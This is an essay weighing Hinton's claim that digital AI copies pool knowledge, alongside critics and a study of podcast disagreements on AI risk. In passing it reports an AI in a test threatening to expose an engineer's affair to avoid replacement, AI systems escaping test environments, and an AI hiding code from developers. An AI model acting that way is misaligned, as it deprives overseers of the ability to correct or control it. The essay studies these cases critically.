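
| What Hinton offers | Kind of support | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same weights can average what they learn | Engineering fact | Developers rely on it whenever they train a large model |
| A thousand students who share weights learn a thousand courses | Analogy | Train copies on different subjects, combine them, and examine the result in every subject |
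| Chatbots know thousands of times more than any person | Estimate with no stated method | Count what each of them knows |
| He found no learning method for analog hardware as good as backpropagation | One researcher's experience | Someone finds such a method |

Only his failed search for an analog method resembles an anecdote. Experiments can also test the analogy of the students, and attempts to merge specialist models have given mixed results.

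Hinton does tell true anecdotes about AI systems' goals. At Queen's University, according to the lecture summary *Geoffrey Hinton*, he described how an AI in a simulated company learned it might be replaced and came up with the idea of threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. This case shows that a model can produce a threat, but not how often models do so or whether they would act on one outside a test. It is relevant to whether people can control AI systems, not to how those systems share knowledge.

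### Thousands of times more than any person

Hinton's estimate of how much chatbots know has varied. In early May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human, while Brown reported a thousand times. In an interview with the company Valence, he said GPT-4 knows "thousands of times more". He gave no count in any of these remarks.

Counting how much a person or a chatbot knows requires a list of things to know. Suppose an examiner writes 100,000 questions about the contents of a large library. If a well-read person answers 2,000 correctly and a chatbot answers 80,000, the chatbot knows 40 times as much by this count. Even a perfect score would be only 50 times the person's. For the chatbot to know more than a thousand times as much, the person would have to answer fewer than 100 questions correctly. The questions would need to be very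 obscure, like Hinton's example of tax filing dates in Slovenia.

Now add 100,000 questions about the person's family, home and job. If she answers 90,000 of these and the chatbot none, she wins by 92,000 to 80,000. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online teaching company Coursera and once led the research group Google Brain, was talking about this sort of knowledge when he appeared with Hinton at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You know more than the AI does." Ng argued that people have built up context over decades of conversations and understand their own businesses. He and Hinton can both be right, because they have different questions in mind.

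The estimates of stored information compared earlier leave room for Hinton's figure, but it is still a loose guess about quantity.

He has also given two explanations for it. Fortune reports that he suggested GPT-4 might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people. He made the same point to the television journalist Scott Pelley, in a passage that Digital Scholarship reproduces. But in the Romanes Lecture, as Gardels quotes it, he described thousands of identical agents sharing what they had learned from different data, and said this was why chatbots can learn so much more than one person.

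Pooling alone cannot explain why GPT-4 knows so much, because averaging gradients across copies only saves time. A single machine would need up to 2,500 years to do what 10,000 copies do in three months, so in practice GPT-4 could not exist without some such division of labor. But its knowledge came from the text, and the training method determined how much of that knowledge fitted into the weights. Stellar Moments also attributes to Hinton the claim that GPT-5 fits a great deal of knowledge into relatively few connections. Pooling cannot explain that either, because averaging adds no connections.

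### Huszár's objections

Hardly any critics have made the charge against knowledge sharing in particular. One exception is Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, who objected in 2023 that copies gain little from sharing if each one learns little from an experience. He used fixed word order as his example.

For example, nearly every English sentence puts the subject before the verb, so a model that has read a million sentences learns almost nothing about word order from one more. If 10,000 copies of the model each read one more sentence and all arrive at the same tiny change Δ, the average is (Δ + … + Δ)/10,000, which is still Δ, so each copy ends up knowing only what it would have known alone.

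Hinton has described a similar effect in people. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a listener learns little from hearing "fish and chips" but much more from "fish and cucumber", because the last word is a surprise. Surprising words also have a larger effect when a language model is trained on text. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct word's logit is the probability the model gave that word, minus 1. If the model gave "chips" a probability of 90 percent, the slope has a size of 0.1. If it gave "cucumber" a probability of 0.1 percent, the size is 0.999, so training pushes that word's logit up about ten times as strongly.

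But averaging dilutes a lesson that only one copy encounters, and it adds little when every copy encounters the same one. Pooling is most useful for lessons that are too rare for one copy to learn quickly but common enough for many copies to encounter, such as a drug side effect that shows up in one patient out of 5,000.

Models have become much more capable since 2023, but this has not refuted Huszár's objection. In reinforcement learning, each attempt still teaches a model very little, and developers make up for it with millions of attempts. The objection is weaker against agents that share text. One agent can spend hours finding something out, write it down, and give the others the whole discovery, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. This can make a group of copies more capable, though it is not the kind of sharing Hinton had in mind.

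Hinton's more recent ideas suggest another reply. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Hinton pointed to AlphaGo, a program that began by imitating expert Go players and became far stronger once it generated its own games to learn from. Hinton thinks AI can do the same in mathematics by making conjectures and testing them. A copy that can choose its own problems could look for surprises instead of reading more sentences with the same word order. This should work best where a computer can check the answers, and less well for questions such as whether a new drug is safe, which a model can't answer by playing against itself.

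Huszár also objected to how Hinton uses his failure to find a good learning method for analog hardware. Failing to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. How weak depends on the chance of finding it if it is there. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a good analog method exists or doesn't, and that Hinton had a one-in-five chance of finding any that exists. After his failure, the probability that one exists is

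(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

The failure has lowered the estimate only from 50 to 44 percent. Even if Hinton had a 50 percent chance of success, the estimate would fall only to a third.

The brain is also a working example of learning on analog hardware. Hinton told Bartlett that nobody knows how the brain gets the information about whether to strengthen a connection. So at least one method exists that he has not found, but whether it or some other analog method could match backpropagation is unknown. Engineers have since run backpropagation on analog hardware, but only to adjust models already trained on digital computers.

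Huszár called Hinton's argument an "interesting narrative", which seems fair. A story with several steps can feel more convincing than any one of them, although each added step makes the whole less likely. If a listener thinks each of Hinton's five premises is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In fact the premises are not equally uncertain. Exact copying and the pooling of gradients are close to certain, while most of the doubt concerns how capable AI will become and whether people can control it. People could also lose control in ways that need no pooling, so doubts about this story lower the overall risk by less than they lower the probability of the story.

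### How far Hinton's authority goes

In Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, a panelist at a Toronto conference where Hinton gave a keynote describes being frustrated that others accepted the coming of superintelligence "based on Hinton's word alone". Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, joked after debating him that it is "very difficult" to disagree with a Nobel laureate on stage, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

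The technology critic Paris Marx, writing on the blog Disconnect, accepts that Hinton has advanced the field but argues that skill in building AI does not make someone an authority on its effects on society. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, agrees that computer scientists are not qualified to predict those effects, according to Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026).

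One of Hinton's forecasts supports the critics. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. According to an AI-written profile on CEOInterviews, he has since conceded that he was wrong, partly because he did not fully understand what radiologists do and partly because demand for health care can grow. Knowing how neural networks work would not have prevented these mistakes about a profession and a market.

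His authority is a strong reason to trust his explanation of how copies average their weights, though nobody needs to rely on it there because any engineer can check. It is a weaker reason to trust his views on how a superintelligence would treat people. His warning is therefore less authoritative than his fame suggests, but that does not make it false. The same standard applies to his opponents, several of whom are also distinguished AI researchers.

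### Criticism of the wider case

Most critics who ask for evidence are writing about AI risk in general. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tests a chain of three claims: AI will improve itself in an intelligence explosion, this will produce superintelligence, and the superintelligence will have lethal aims. He finds no instance of any of them in 60 years and concludes that fear of this outcome lacks "empirical warrant". He argues that the fear distracts governments from harms already observable, such as job losses, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

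Some of his evidence is poor. One of his charts shows a smooth line labeled as the observed progress of AI, but he calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula that turns computing power into expected performance. The line would have shown no sudden acceleration even if AI systems had begun to improve themselves. Another chart shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. He also lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observable harms, though these are jobs that people may lose later.

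His better argument is that a long absence of evidence should make people more skeptical. The same reasoning applies to Hinton's failed search and has the same limit. Sixty years without self-improving AI is little evidence against it if, for most of that time, computers were far too weak for anyone to expect it. His claim that people made every important advance themselves is also harder to defend since Anthropic reported how much of its research Claude was leading in 2026, even if people still supervised the work.

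None of El Louadi's three claims concerns copying or pooling. Hinton's route to superhuman knowledge does not require an intelligence explosion, because human engineers could keep training larger models on more data with more copies. El Louadi could be entirely right about self-improvement, and most of Hinton's argument about knowledge sharing would still hold. He engages with Hinton's conclusion only on control, where he finds no sign of dangerous aims that ordinary engineering cannot correct.

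In his disagreement with Hinton in Las Vegas, Ng also accused leading AI companies of spreading fear so that lawmakers would restrict models with published weights, and he objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford researcher who appeared with them, asked for "science, not science fiction". In Buntz's account, nobody mentions averaging weights, and Ng comes closest to disputing Hinton's claims about machine knowledge when he makes his point about context.

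Hinton answered by mentioning AI systems that had recently escaped from test environments and recent research at the University of Toronto on a new kind of computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He said an ordinary worm looks for the same weakness everywhere, while this one uses language models to find a new weakness on each machine. One example can show that this kind of copying is possible, though not that it is common, and for a security engineer that may be enough reason to prepare.

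Ng used anecdotes as well. He argued that AI has replaced few workers, citing a survey that an unnamed chief executive had described to him, in which AI accounted for 1.4 percent of layoffs. The figure may be about right, since Buntz cites a Gallup survey in which 1 percent of laid-off workers blamed AI or automation. But Ng also said he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up with people's knowledge of context for "many decades", and he offered no more measurement for that forecast than Hinton does for his. The forecast also depends on how much of that context stays in people's heads. A company that lets its AI agents read every email, contract and meeting transcript gives all of them much of that context at once.

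### Evidence for a forecast

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so it would be unreasonable to demand observations of it before taking the danger seriously. Engineers can predict what load a new bridge will carry before it is built because they have tested the steel and have formulas that worked for earlier bridges. Hinton has evidence comparable to the steel tests, since developers copy models and average gradients every day. But he has no comparable formula for predicting, from how much a system knows, whether people can control it.

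The Pebblebed company blog post *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that worries about superintelligence, including Hinton's, are "not falsifiable enough" to justify extreme measures such as an international ban on AI research. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could prove it wrong. According to the post, "intelligence" has no technical definition that anyone could use to prove what a more intelligent machine can do.

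The post instead uses hardness, a concept from the mathematical study of how many steps a problem requires. Some problems appear to have no fast solution, however clever the solver, and copying the solver does not change this. If the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, it takes 2*ⁿ* attempts. Ten thousand copies that divide the attempts perfectly can handle only about 13 more choices than one copy in the same time, because 2¹³ is 8,192. Modern encryption relies on hard problems for this reason.

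These limits are a useful correction to the idea that enough copies could do anything. But people face the same limits and still build weapons and deceive one another, often with solutions that are just good enough. An AI system could be dangerous without solving the hardest problems, because it would only need to do better than the people trying to stop it.

The complaint about falsifiability also applies to some of Hinton's claims more than others. Engineers can test whether copies pool different skills without losing any. Hinton's prediction that AI will surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, which Lichtenberg reports, can be checked when the decade ends. His 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years is much harder to test. Survival would not refute it, since he considers that the most likely outcome, and extinction would leave nobody to check. This difficulty matters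 more for a ban on AI research, which needs far stronger evidence than a rule that developers must record who holds copies of their weights.

Better evidence about pooling might not settle the dispute in any case. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. They had language models extract the premises behind each guest's conclusions and then compare optimists with pessimists in pairs. A disagreement counted as a root if it would remain after the pair had settled their other disagreements. On existential risk, the results were:

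| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. They disagreed about present facts only half as often as the number of factual premises would suggest. The study covers the guests of one podcast, and language models decided what counted as a disagreement. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning, but that check did not cover the models' judgments about disagreement. Still, the pattern fits the dispute over Hinton, whose critics rarely deny that a model can be copied.

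Two people in the study both assume that digital knowledge is easy to move, but use that assumption to support opposite conclusions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, expects AI breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody can keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, argues that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code where its developers would not find them. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement mainly to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.
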